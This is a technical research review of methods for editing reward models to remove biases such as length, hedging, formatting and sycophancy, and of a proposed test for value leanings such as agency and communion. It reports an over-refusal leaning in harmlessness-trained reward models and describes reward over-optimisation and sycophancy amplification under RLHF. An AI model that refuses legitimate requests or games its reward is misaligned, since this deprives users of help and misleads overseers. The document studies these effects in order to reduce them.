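BiasReducer would need measurements of agency and communion for tens of thousands of responses, as well as rewrites that make an answer more or less agentic. Counting words from the psychologists' dictionary would be an easy way to get the measurements, but the coordinate would then learn to track vocabulary. Ratings from a language model would come closer to the value itself. If developers could produce only the measurements or only the rewrites, the measurements seem more valuable. On JudgeBiasBench, the multi-edit gain fell from 6.9 points to 2.8 without measurements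 and to about 5.8 without rewrites. Results on the other two benchmarks were less clear.

The accuracy budget would be easy to apply to values and is worth copying. The rule of choosing the largest change in scores that the budget permits should not be copied. It suits stylistic faults, where less influence is usually better, but a developer editing a value has a target, such as an equal average score for matched answers, and should stop on reaching it.

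SteerRM would be the hardest to adapt because its pairs differ only in markup, and pairs that differ only in a value don't exist. Advice to take the job and advice to stay near friends must use different words, so a feature that separates them might represent a topic such as moving house, salaries or friendship instead of the value. The method would probably also need several hundred pairs, since the gain on the Hard split was only 1.4 points with 100 formatting pairs, compared with 9.2 with 500.

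Features for values such as agency would also lie deeper in the network than features for markup. Markup is visible in single tokens, so a network can detect it in its first few layers. In language models, Liscio and colleagues read values best near the last layer, and Han and colleagues steered them best in the middle layers. The autoencoders that Sun and colleagues used stop working well on reward models after layer 9, where reconstruction errors grow by orders of magnitude. A researcher looking for agency would therefore have to train new autoencoders on the reward model's own hidden states. One precedent is SARM, whose autoencoder Zhang and colleagues trained only on the last token of each sentence to capture the whole sentence's meaning. This raised the RewardBench 2 score from 71.5 to 73.6 compared with training on all tokens.

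An early-layer edit would also have trouble with the reversal between "greatest thing" and "worst thing" prompts. A feature in layer 2 that responds to the word "friends" would probably be active under both. Zeroing it would remove information that later layers need to determine whether "friends" is a good answer to the question.

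## Do the edits hold on new data, in other models and under optimisation?

Edits to reward models often still work on new data and when a developer optimises a language model against the edited scores, though usually less well than on the data used to build the edits. Copying an edit from one reward model to another is riskier, and in one case it damaged the second model's ability to judge content. All of this evidence concerns length, hedging, formatting and sycophancy, and no one appears to have run these tests on agency or communion.

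### New data

Fein and colleagues built their main length direction from school mathematics problems alone. They then measured the Spearman correlation between reward and answer length on RewardBench 2, whose prompts are much more varied:

| Model | Correlation before the edit | Correlation after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.305 |
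| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 |

The edit worked very well on DeBERTa, which rewarded length on both datasets. In the other four models the correlation was already positive, and the edit pushed it further from zero. Only the rise in AllenAI-Llama-8B was statistically significant. (The paper's confidence interval for Skywork-Llama-8B after the edit, 0.256 to 0.298, doesn't contain the reported value of 0.305, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.)

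Fein and colleagues expected these increases, because the newer models had penalised verbose answers to mathematics problems and the edit removes that penalty. But the penalty seems to be specific to mathematics, or at least too weak elsewhere to outweigh whatever makes longer answers score higher. An edit to the final hidden state applies to every prompt, so a correction that works for one kind of question may not suit others. An agency edit fitted to career advice could likewise make a reward model less balanced on questions about family.

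The table may still exaggerate the problem, because it pools answers to different prompts, while rankings depend only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If prompts that need longer answers also tend to produce higher scores, reward and length will be correlated even if length has no effect on how the model ranks answers to the same prompt.

The hedging edit carried over more clearly. It changed the preferred response in 257 cases on RewardBench 2, and Fein and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response in those cases expressed, from 1 to 10. The responses preferred before the edit averaged 2.40, and those preferred after it averaged 3.29. So the direction still tracked hedging on prompts very unlike the short questions used to build it, though the ratings don't show whether the extra hedging was justified.

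BiasReducer chooses among edits for seven attributes, and its results suggest that no single edit is best everywhere. For a small Qwen-based reward model, it ranked sycophancy first on RM-Bench Hard and length first on Arena-StyleConflict. It applied the length edit on both benchmarks, at a strength of 0.5 on RM-Bench Hard and 1.5 on Arena-StyleConflict. A strength of 1.5 goes past neutral and penalises length.

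Liu and colleagues compared these choices with two fixed rules. One always applied the sycophancy edit, and the other always applied whichever edit did best on the original validation data. The table shows average gains in accuracy across five reward models, in percentage points:

| Rule for choosing one edit | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sycophancy | 3.9 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
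| Always the best on validation data | 6.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Chosen for each dataset | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |

Choosing an edit for each dataset helped a lot on JudgeBiasBench, where BiasReducer made a separate choice for each of seven kinds of bias. But the benefit isn't consistent. The edit that did best on validation data worked slightly better than choosing for each dataset on RM-Bench Hard, and it also worked better on Arena-StyleConflict for two of the five reward models.

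BiasReducer also used the benchmark responses to select its edits, but not the labels showing which response in each pair was better. Its gains therefore show what a developer can achieve with a sample of the new data, not how well an edit works on unseen data. The sample can be fairly small. With 100 response pairs for each part of JudgeBiasBench, BiasReducer made the same choice as with the full set 89% of the time on average, but only 66% for the 8B GRM.

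### Other reward models

The best test of copying an edit comes from SteerRM, which switches off sparse features that respond to Markdown. Sun and colleagues found ten such features in a Skywork reward model and switched off the same ones in five others. All six models are built on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench before and after:

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
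|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 87.8 → 75.9 | 73.4 → 70.0 | 47.5 → 56.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 72.7 | 73.7 → 72.6 | 53.7 → 67.9 |
| AllenAI, from Llama base | 85.5 → 72.4 | 73.3 → 70.1 | 51.0 → 52.3 |
| AllenAI, from Llama Instruct | 90.7 → 75.9 | 75.8 → 75.7 | 43.8 → 52.0 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 |

The copied features raised accuracy on the Hard split in all five models, by 12.1 points on average. Features chosen separately for each model raised it by only 6.9 points on average. But the copied features also lowered accuracy on the Normal split, where both answers have the same style, by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 points for each model's own features.

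Editing Tulu 3 with copied features nearly doubled its accuracy on the Hard split but reversed its preference for formatting into a mild preference for plain text. It became more accurate when the wrong answer had the elaborate style than when the right answer did. It also lost 10.4 points on the Normal split, compared with 0.2 points when Sun and colleagues used its own features. They suggest that the copied features carried information that Tulu 3 uses to judge clarity or structure.

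Reward models with the same base can therefore share features but use them differently. A direction for agency found in one Llama-based reward model might well exist in another, but the second model's head could give it a different weight or combine it with a useful feature.

Copying a vector between Llama and Gemma is harder still. Often it isn't even possible, because the hidden states have different lengths. They have 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. Equal lengths wouldn't help much, because the coordinates have no shared meaning. If R is a rotation, then

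(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

so rotating both the final hidden states and the reward head leaves every score unchanged. Two networks could therefore compute the same scores with agency along (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. Removing (1, 0) from the second network would leave agency untouched and delete something else.

To find the direction in the Gemma-based model, a developer should reuse the matched agentic and communal answers and estimate it again, rather than transfer the vector from the Llama-based model. A researcher could instead run the same texts through both models and fit a linear map, h_Gemma ≈ A·h_Llama + c, which would turn a difference of means δ in the Llama-based model into Aδ in the Gemma-based one. But those texts could include the matched answers, and estimating the direction from them directly avoids the errors of the map.

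Sun and colleagues succeeded with a Gemma-based reward model by searching for its formatting features afresh. Their result shows that the procedure works for both model families, but not that an edit found in one will work in the other.

The strength of an edit also has to be re-estimated for each model, because the best strength for Fein and colleagues' confidence edit differed even between models trained on the same preference pairs.

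### How choosing the best answer magnifies a small bias

A bias that is barely visible in pairwise tests can matter much more under optimisation. The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how this changes the frequency of a trait:

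new frequency − old frequency = N·Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here g is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 otherwise. U is the answer's reward quantile, the share of the language model's answers to that prompt that score no higher. The covariance is taken over the answers the language model would ordinarily write.

The formula works because best-of-N multiplies each answer's probability by N·U^(N−1), if there are no ties. With N at 64, this factor is close to 64 for the highest-scoring answers, about 34 at the 99th percentile, and only 0.08 at the 90th. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on which answers are in the top few percent.

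Suppose a language model gives agentic and communal advice equally often. The scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the agentic average is 0.5 higher. An edit then reduces that gap to 0.2. The table gives the approximate share of chosen answers that are agentic:

| Number of candidates | Before the edit, gap of 0.5 (%) | After the edit, gap of 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
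| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 63 | 55 |
| 16 | 71 | 59 |
| 64 | 77 | 62 |
| 256 | 81 | 64 |

The edit clearly helps, but a pairwise test could understate the bias that remains. In such a test on the edited model, a random agentic answer would beat a random communal one only 56% of the time. If each answer were chosen from 256 candidates, nearly two-thirds of the chosen answers would be agentic.

The share rises because a gap between the averages of two bell curves has a larger effect at the extremes. At a score x above the midpoint between the two averages, agentic answers outnumber communal ones by a factor of e^(gap·x). With a gap of 0.5, the factor is 1.6 at x = 1 and 4.5 at x = 3.

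Reinforcement learning can shift a model's answers further than best-of-64, which can make an answer at most 64 times as likely as before. The idealised version of RLHF has no such limit. In the edited example, idealised RLHF multiplies the odds of an agentic answer by e^(0.2β), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. The share of agentic answers would be 55% at β = 1 and 73% at β = 5.

Shapira and colleagues also show that the change depends on how mixed the language model's answers were to begin with. For small β, it is approximately

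β · p(1 − p) · (difference in average reward)

where p is the trait's original frequency. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.02 when p is 98%. A reward model's value bias should therefore matter most for questions on which the language model could easily go either way, as many personal dilemmas are.

This is a special case of reward over-optimisation, in which a language model keeps earning higher scores without getting better. In the standard demonstration, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained small reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judgement. As they optimised against a small model, the scores it gave kept rising, while the larger model's scores rose and then fell.

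### Best-of-64 after a length edit

Fein and colleagues tested their length edit on answers written by Llama 3.2 1B, with 64 answers to each prompt. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, and GSM8K, the set of mathematics problems. For AlpacaEval, they built a new direction instead of reusing the one from the mathematics problems. They contrasted the two longest answers with the two shortest for each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts, then tested the direction on 512 others. The results therefore show that the edit generalises to new prompts of the same kind, but not whether it generalises to a new kind of prompt.

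The correlations below are between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. The win rate is how often AlpacaEval's automatic judge preferred the edited model's choice to the original model's, after adjusting for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval correlation | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2 | 71.5 → 71.3 |
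| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5 | 68.3 → 68.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8 | 65.8 → 65.7 |

The edit moved every correlation towards zero and improved the choices of four of the five models. In the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the length bias almost disappeared, but the choices got significantly worse. Its mild preference for shorter answers may have been useful, or the length direction may have overlapped with something else useful.

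On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models had hardly any length bias among answers to the same question, with correlations between −0.024 and 0.030, so there was little to correct. Reassuringly, the edit lowered their accuracy by at most 0.2 points when selecting among 64 candidates.

Fein and colleagues also tested a rival correction by Huang and colleagues, which adjusts scores using a relationship between reward and length estimated across all prompts. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average was 0.116, slightly larger than the 0.10 in the unedited models. A developer who checked only the pooled figure would have thought the correction had worked. Developers could make the same mistake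 with values if agentic answers score higher on average only because they are common on prompts that get high scores.

### Choosing answers and training language models with BiasReducer

Liu and colleagues put BiasReducer through best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, using a reward model built on Mistral 7B. They chose the edits on one set of prompts and tested them on another. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the chosen answers from 1 to 10 and judged whether each was unnecessarily verbose. The table compares the original reward model with the version that combines up to four edits:

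| Language model | Candidates | Quality | Verbose answers (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65 → 55 | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64 → 55 | 253 → 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65 → 59 | 265 → 228 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70 → 57 | 263 → 225 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72 → 57 | 263 → 218 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74 → 62 | 267 → 225 |

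The edited model chose less verbose answers in every comparison, with no loss of quality. But its choices became somewhat more verbose as the number of candidates rose from 16 to 256, as expected if part of the bias remained. For Qwen3-4B, the edit's advantage shrank from 10 points to 6.

Liu and colleagues ran the training test with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a language model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. They trained each language model once with the original reward model and once with the edited one, keeping everything else the same, then tested both versions on 100 new prompts.

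| Language model | Reward model used in training | Quality | Verbose answers (%) | Sycophantic answers (%) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53 | 6 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74 | 8 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58 | 4 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66 | 6 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70 | 11 | 318 |
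| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55 | 3 | 291 |

Training language models with the edited reward model is the most realistic test in any of the editing studies, and the results were good. Training Qwen3-4B with the original reward model raised verbosity by 21 points, and the edit prevented about three-quarters of that increase. Llama 3.2 3B trained with the edited reward model became less verbose than before training. Quality was higher or about the same.

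The sycophancy results are weaker evidence because the counts are small, at 8 answers against 4 for Qwen3-4B and 11 against 3 for Llama 3.2 3B. Each combination was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could also account for some of the improvement. The Mistral-based reward model was a favourable choice because, of the five that Liu and colleagues edited, it gained the most on both Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench. Other reward models would probably show smaller effects.

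Editing can slow training by shrinking the differences between scores. GRPO may also mask this effect, because its standard form divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels the shrinkage.

Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a sycophancy penalty from the reward. To set its scale, they measured how much the reward and the sycophancy score varied among 32 comments on the same poem, then made the penalty's typical variation 75% of the reward's. This is a sensible way to choose the penalty's strength for best-of-N sampling, because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect which answer is selected.

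Liu and colleagues did not test HARVE, their method for removing several directions from the reward head, under either form of optimisation. This is a significant gap because all of HARVE's chosen strengths go past neutral, to the point of penalising the features. A reward model that mildly penalises a feature may do well on a benchmark where many flawed answers have that feature, but a language model trained on its scores could learn to avoid the feature even when it is appropriate.

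### What linear removal leaves behind

Removing a direction does not necessarily remove the concept. Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) is the classic demonstration in word vectors. Earlier researchers had tried to remove gender bias by projecting out a gender direction, so that "nurse", for example, was no closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg found that words with the same original bias still clustered together, with "nurse" close to other stereotypically female occupations, and that a nonlinear classifier could usually recover a word's original bias.

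For example, suppose that the hidden states for agentic answers are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for communal answers are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference of means to remove, and no linear readout can fully separate them. But multiplying the two numbers in each state gives 1 for every agentic answer and −1 for every communal one.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that a probe is likely to use features that only correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then leaves some of the concept in place and takes away some of the correlated features. Repeating the removal can eventually destroy information that the model needs for its main task.

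An edit to the final hidden state can equalise average scores but leave their spreads different, even though a linear reward head can't multiply two parts of that state together. The spreads matter because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning respond to the whole distribution of scores. Suppose that after an edit, agentic and communal answers are equally common and both average 0, but agentic scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 and communal scores 1.0. If both follow bell curves, a random agentic answer beats a random communal one exactly half the time, so the two most obvious checks, average score and pairwise win rate, would both show no bias.

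In the idealised version of RLHF, though, each group's total probability grows in proportion to the average of exp(β·r). For a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation s, that average is exp(β²s²/2). The share of agentic answers would rise from 50% to 55% at β = 1 and to 71% at β = 2, because more of the highest scores belong to agentic answers. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about sycophancy, where rare answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change as β grows, even if sycophantic answers score lower on average.

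If a classifier can't detect an attribute after an edit, that does not guarantee that the reward will stop depending on it on new data. When Fein and colleagues removed one length direction from Skywork-Llama-8B using the mathematics problems, a new linear classifier could barely detect length, with an AUROC of 0.59. In their AlpacaEval test, the same reward model kept about two-thirds of its correlation between reward and length, the largest share of the five models tested. The two tests used different answers and directions, so they don't contradict each other, but the first would have predicted the second poorly.

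### Steering vectors that fail on some inputs

Research on language models also suggests that an average effect can hide failures on individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each input and found that it varied widely. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on close to half of the inputs. Many vectors still worked after reasonable changes to the prompt, but others did not.

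Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier attempt to steer two Llama 2 chat models with a sycophancy vector. Subtracting the vector made the models less sycophantic, as intended, but so did adding it. A researcher who tested only subtraction would have concluded that the vector controlled sycophancy.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* links such failures to the examples used to build the vector. Steering works better when the differences between paired examples point in similar directions. This is easy to check for agency and communion by scaling each difference between an agentic and a communal hidden state to length one, then computing c, the average cosine similarity between pairs of these differences. With many examples, the average cosine between an individual difference and their mean is about √c. If c is 0.1, that is only about 0.32, so the mean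 direction would describe most individual differences poorly.

These problems take a different form in reward models, because steering at the final hidden state shifts every score equally. Ablating the direction there fails when an answer's position along it doesn't reflect how agentic the answer is. Edits to earlier layers could have the same problems as steering in language models.

### Further training

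Developers sometimes continue training a reward model on new preference data, which could undo an edit. None of the editing studies tested this, but the Bradley-Terry loss shows what would happen to the reward head. After one training step on a pair, the head's weight on a direction v changes by

η · (1 − σ(Δr)) · (v·Δh)

where η is the learning rate, Δr is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and Δh is the same difference between their hidden states. If chosen responses tend to lie further along v, the weight will grow back. If they lie further along it about as often as not, the changes will largely cancel.

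This is encouraging for edits to agency and communion if, as research on language models suggests, ordinary preference pairs contain little information about values. An edit for length would probably be less durable, because people often prefer longer answers. But the formula covers only the head, and further training usually changes the layers below it too. Those layers could start to encode the value along directions that still affect the head's output.

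Editing can also make a reward model more sensitive to further training. The factor 1 − σ(Δr) is tiny when the model scores the chosen response much higher than the rejected one, and edits tend to shrink that gap. Fein and colleagues' combined edit roughly halved the average gap in Skywork-Qwen-8B. For a pair with exactly the average gap, the factor becomes about 170 times larger but is still only 0.004.

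## What would a fair test on agency and communion look like?

A fair test would separately measure how far an edit closes the value gap, how much it reduces the reward model's accuracy on facts, and whether the model still scores answers correctly when they ought to stress one value or the other. No published study appears to have probed, ablated or steered agency, communion, warmth, competence or moral foundations inside a reward model. Such a test could use the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and have released.

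### The closest existing experiment

The nearest precedent concerns helpfulness and harmlessness and edits neurons (single units in the network) instead of directions. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpful part of Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, the harmless part, or both. They then zeroed the 10% of neurons most active on the relevant data. In models trained on the harmless part, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points. In models trained on the helpful part, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

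Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons promotes its own value and often suppresses the other. Two of their tests suggest a simpler explanation. In one, the right response is always to refuse a request. In the other, the requests only sound dangerous, and the right response is always to help.

| Test | Harmless models (%) | Helpful models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Should refuse | 98.7 → 71.2 | 11.5 → 27.5 |
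| Should help | 5.8 → 32.8 | 91.4 → 70.1 |

A model that preferred every refusal would get 100% on "should refuse" and 0% on "should help". The harmless models came close to that before the edit. The edit greatly weakened their leaning towards refusal, which raised their "should help" score and lowered their "should refuse" score by about the same amount. Their average over the two tests was 52% both before and after, so they could barely tell the two kinds of request apart even before the edit.

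In the experiment, the two values also shared many neurons. The overlap (neurons in both sets, divided by neurons in either) was about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution across layers. In models trained on both objectives, zeroing the shared neurons lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while zeroing the neurons unique to either value lowered them by at most 1.2.

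Agency and communion may share neurons too, but that wouldn't rule out a linear edit that changes one without changing the other. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two neurons but are perpendicular.

### What accuracy means when the target is a value

The correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on a preference for length, but when an editor removes a value, the benchmark's labels may depend on that value. Suppose that in a tenth of a benchmark's pairs, the choice is between an answer that stresses closeness and one that stresses independence, and annotators chose closeness 70% of the time. A reward model that always favours closeness gets 70% of those pairs right, and a neutral one gets 50%. Neutralising the model therefore lowers its overall accuracy by two points even if its other rankings are unchanged, whereas a two-point drop on mathematics would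 be real damage.

Preference data can certainly teach a reward model values. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two versions of an OpenAssistant reward model, one from before training on hh-rlhf and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features, and the researchers estimated how much each feature added to the reward:

reward = prompt effect + Σ β · (1 if the text has the feature, otherwise 0) + error

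They call β the feature's imprint. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. For scale, the trained model's rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2.

Adding agency and communion to the list of features would show whether annotators cared about them. If the imprint of communion barely changed during training, the leaning probably came from the base model, and removing it should barely reduce accuracy on the training labels. If the imprint grew, an edit would also remove something the annotators preferred.

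The labels are also noisy. The trained model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. On pairs that the model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the human label 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs the model got right both times. GPT-4 Turbo also rated the two answers equal on helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. A small fall in accuracy after an edit could come from pairs with doubtful labels, so the test should include pairs where nobody disputes which answer is better.

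### Choosing a neutral point

Even a perfect edit needs a target for the average score gap between matched agentic and communal answers. Zero is a simple choice, but it isn't obviously neutral. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of g means that the agentic answer wins with probability σ(g). If 60% of people preferred the agentic answers, the matching gap would be log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Ablation with strength α along the difference of means multiplies the average gap by 1 − α. A reward model with a gap of 0.6 would need a strength of about 0.3 to reach 0.41. One with a gap of −0.4 would need about 2, which reverses its preference. An editor who wanted a gap of zero would use a strength of 1 for both.

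A target can also come from data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) selects neurons whose activity tracks an unwanted feature and fixes each neuron's activity at its median over a validation set. For a value such as agency, that median would depend heavily on the prompts. A set full of career questions would give a different median from one full of questions about bereavement.

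Averaging over existing reward models wouldn't help either, because they can share the same leanings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven of them on 493 survey questions with no correct answer and compared the results with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education, which no developer is likely to have chosen.

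Elle's absolute measure of agreement needs care in an editing experiment, because an edit that only shrinks every reward could seem to make the model more representative. The measure turns the rewards for a question's options into shares proportional to e^r, where r is the option's reward. If two options have rewards of 2 and 0, their shares are 88% and 12%. Halving the rewards changes the shares to 73% and 27%, which is closer to a population that splits 60–40, although the model still ranks the options the same way.

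The case for editing the inherited leaning is that nobody chose it. A team might pick Gemma over Llama for its size or licence and unknowingly change how its assistant advises people about jobs and friendships. The case is particularly strong when two reward models were trained on identical preference pairs, because annotators' wishes can't explain why the models differ.

The case against editing is that it also imposes a choice. It replaces an accident with one developer's judgement, which users can't see and may not share. The inherited leaning at least reflects a vast amount of human writing, and a tool that removes a leaning can just as easily install one. But once a developer knows about the leaning, keeping it is a choice too. These objections are better reasons for the developer to publish the target and explain how they chose it than to leave the model alone.

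One of two alternatives to a fixed edit is to tell the reward model whose values to apply. Elle tried three kinds of prompt that described a demographic group, and their effects were small (0.064 to 0.148). Most models matched the group better without the prompt. These were older reward models, and the prompts named groups instead of values, so a plain instruction to weigh achievement and friendship equally is still worth including as a baseline.

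The other approach is to make the values explicit. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes each response by six features, one for each moral foundation in a revised questionnaire, and gives each annotator a separate set of weights on those features. Anyone can then see and dispute the weights. But this requires a new reward function and doesn't repair an existing one.

### Matched answers and held-out topics

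The two models trained on the Skywork pairs suit the experiment best because they kept the value gap. Before starting, a researcher should confirm that each has a single linear reward head. They should also train a few more models from each base with Christian and colleagues' public code, so that they don't mistake a quirk of one run for a property of Llama or Gemma.

The test would mainly use about 600 questions on six topics, such as careers, moving home, money, education, illness and family conflict. Each question would have an agentic answer and a communal one, matched for length, tone and quality of advice, plus an answer that stresses both values and one that stresses neither. All should fit within the 1,024-token limit used in the models' training. Human raters should confirm that the answers differ in the intended value.

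The two answers should always respond to the same question. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) reports that linear probes can recover a language model's impression of how warm and competent a prompt's writer is. If agentic answers were paired with questions from confident people, the direction could reflect traits of the person asking instead of the advice.

The researcher would fit the difference-of-means direction at the final hidden state on five topics, test it on the sixth, and repeat until each topic had been held out once. This is much harder than testing on new questions about the same topic, because a direction that only tracked words about salaries would fail. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), a dataset of sentences annotated for warmth and competence, would further check whether the direction captures anything beyond the style of the matched answers.

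Most of the software for this test already exists. Nadaf's library accepts user-supplied concepts and supports both model families. Measured with this library, the score difference between two answers in the Llama-based Skywork model typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers, so the final layer is a reasonable place to start.

### Controls that could embarrass the result

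Random directions are the usual control, but they make the test too easy to pass. In a model with 3,072 dimensions, like Llama 3.2 3B, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the reward head, so removing it does almost nothing. By contrast, removing any one of the six concept directions that Nadaf measured in the Skywork model would reduce the head's squared length by 6% to 12%.

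A fairer control has the same similarity to the head as the value direction. If c is that similarity, ŵ is the head scaled to length one, and u is a random unit vector perpendicular to it, the control is

c·ŵ + √(1 − c²)·u

Removing this vector changes the head by exactly as much as removing the value direction. A second control would be to refit the direction after swapping the "agentic" and "communal" labels in a random half of the pairs.

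An experiment on a language model shows why a fair test needs a random-direction control. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing the direction for a moral foundation from OLMo-2 7B harmed text about that foundation more than text about the others, as removing a real value direction should. The difference grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. But the experiment did not include a random direction for comparison, and the paper acknowledges that interfering with any stable direction might have a similar effect.

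A fair test needs a separate control for pleasantness. When Revel and colleagues had a language model reword a sample of hh-rlhf texts, the reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of an error rose by 13% when the chosen text became less positive and by 12% when the rejected text became more positive. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate moral, grammatical and economic senses of "good". In the Skywork reward model, Nadaf's directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.92, so they evidently share a component too.

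The researcher should fit a pleasantness direction to answers that give the same advice in a warmer or cooler tone, and a quality direction to right and wrong answers. If removing either one closes the value gap as much as removing the value direction does, the experiment hasn't isolated a value.

The test should also check neighbouring values. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), a vector meant to raise Gemma 4's loyalty score raised it by 5.7, but also raised authority by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that steering a language model away from sycophancy made it less warm, even after the researchers removed the overlap between the two vectors. Since warmth is close to communion, the test should record sycophancy before and after the edit.

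### What to measure

The value gap comes from the open questions, where neither answer is right. The researcher should divide it by the model's average score difference between right and wrong answers on a fixed set of mathematics problems. Suppose an edit reduces the value gap from 0.6 to 0.3 and the mathematics difference from 3 to 1.5. The ratio stays at 0.2, so the edit has only shrunk the scores. The ratio also lets the researcher compare the Llama-based model with the Gemma-based one.

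Answer pairs from mathematics and code can show whether an edit makes the reward model less accurate on ordinary tasks. If the edit changes the preferred answer in 3% of pairs, the change in accuracy measured on 2,000 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. A few hundred pairs would be too few to detect a one-point loss.

A fair test needs a right answer for each value-laden pair, which the user's stated priorities can supply. The user might write "My career comes first this year" in one version of a question and "Staying close to my friends matters most to me" in another, with the same two answers offered each time. The agentic answer is right in the first version and the communal answer is right in the second. As with the two refusal tests, the average of the two accuracies measures how well the model follows the user's priorities, and the difference between them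 measures how far it leans toward agency or communion.

Suppose a Llama-based model gets 95% when the agentic answer is right and 75% when the communal one is. An edit that brought both to 85% would remove the leaning toward agentic answers without lowering average accuracy. Bringing both to 60% would also remove the leaning, but the model would lose most of its ability to follow what the user said.

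Negative framings help show what kind of direction the researcher has found. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* distinguishes a descriptive probe, which tracks what something is, from an evaluative one, which tracks how much the model values it. When the context changes what is preferable, only the evaluative probe's readings should change with it. To test this, the researcher would ask for the worst advice instead of the best, and for "the worst thing ever" instead of "the greatest". If the direction's readings reverse, it at least partly measures how well an answer suits the question, and removing it is risky. Testing the edited model on undisputed pairs, such as "war" against "music", would show how much of its ability to judge answers the edit destroys.

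### Results for and against a separable axis

The researcher should set thresholds before looking at the results. Reasonable ones would be closing at least half of the value gap on new topics and losing no more than one point on mathematics and code.

| Test | Evidence for a separable linear axis | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | The edit closes most of the gap on the topic left out | The gap closes only on the topics used for fitting |
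| Single words | A direction fitted to advice also narrows the gap between the two models' word rankings | Word rankings hardly change |
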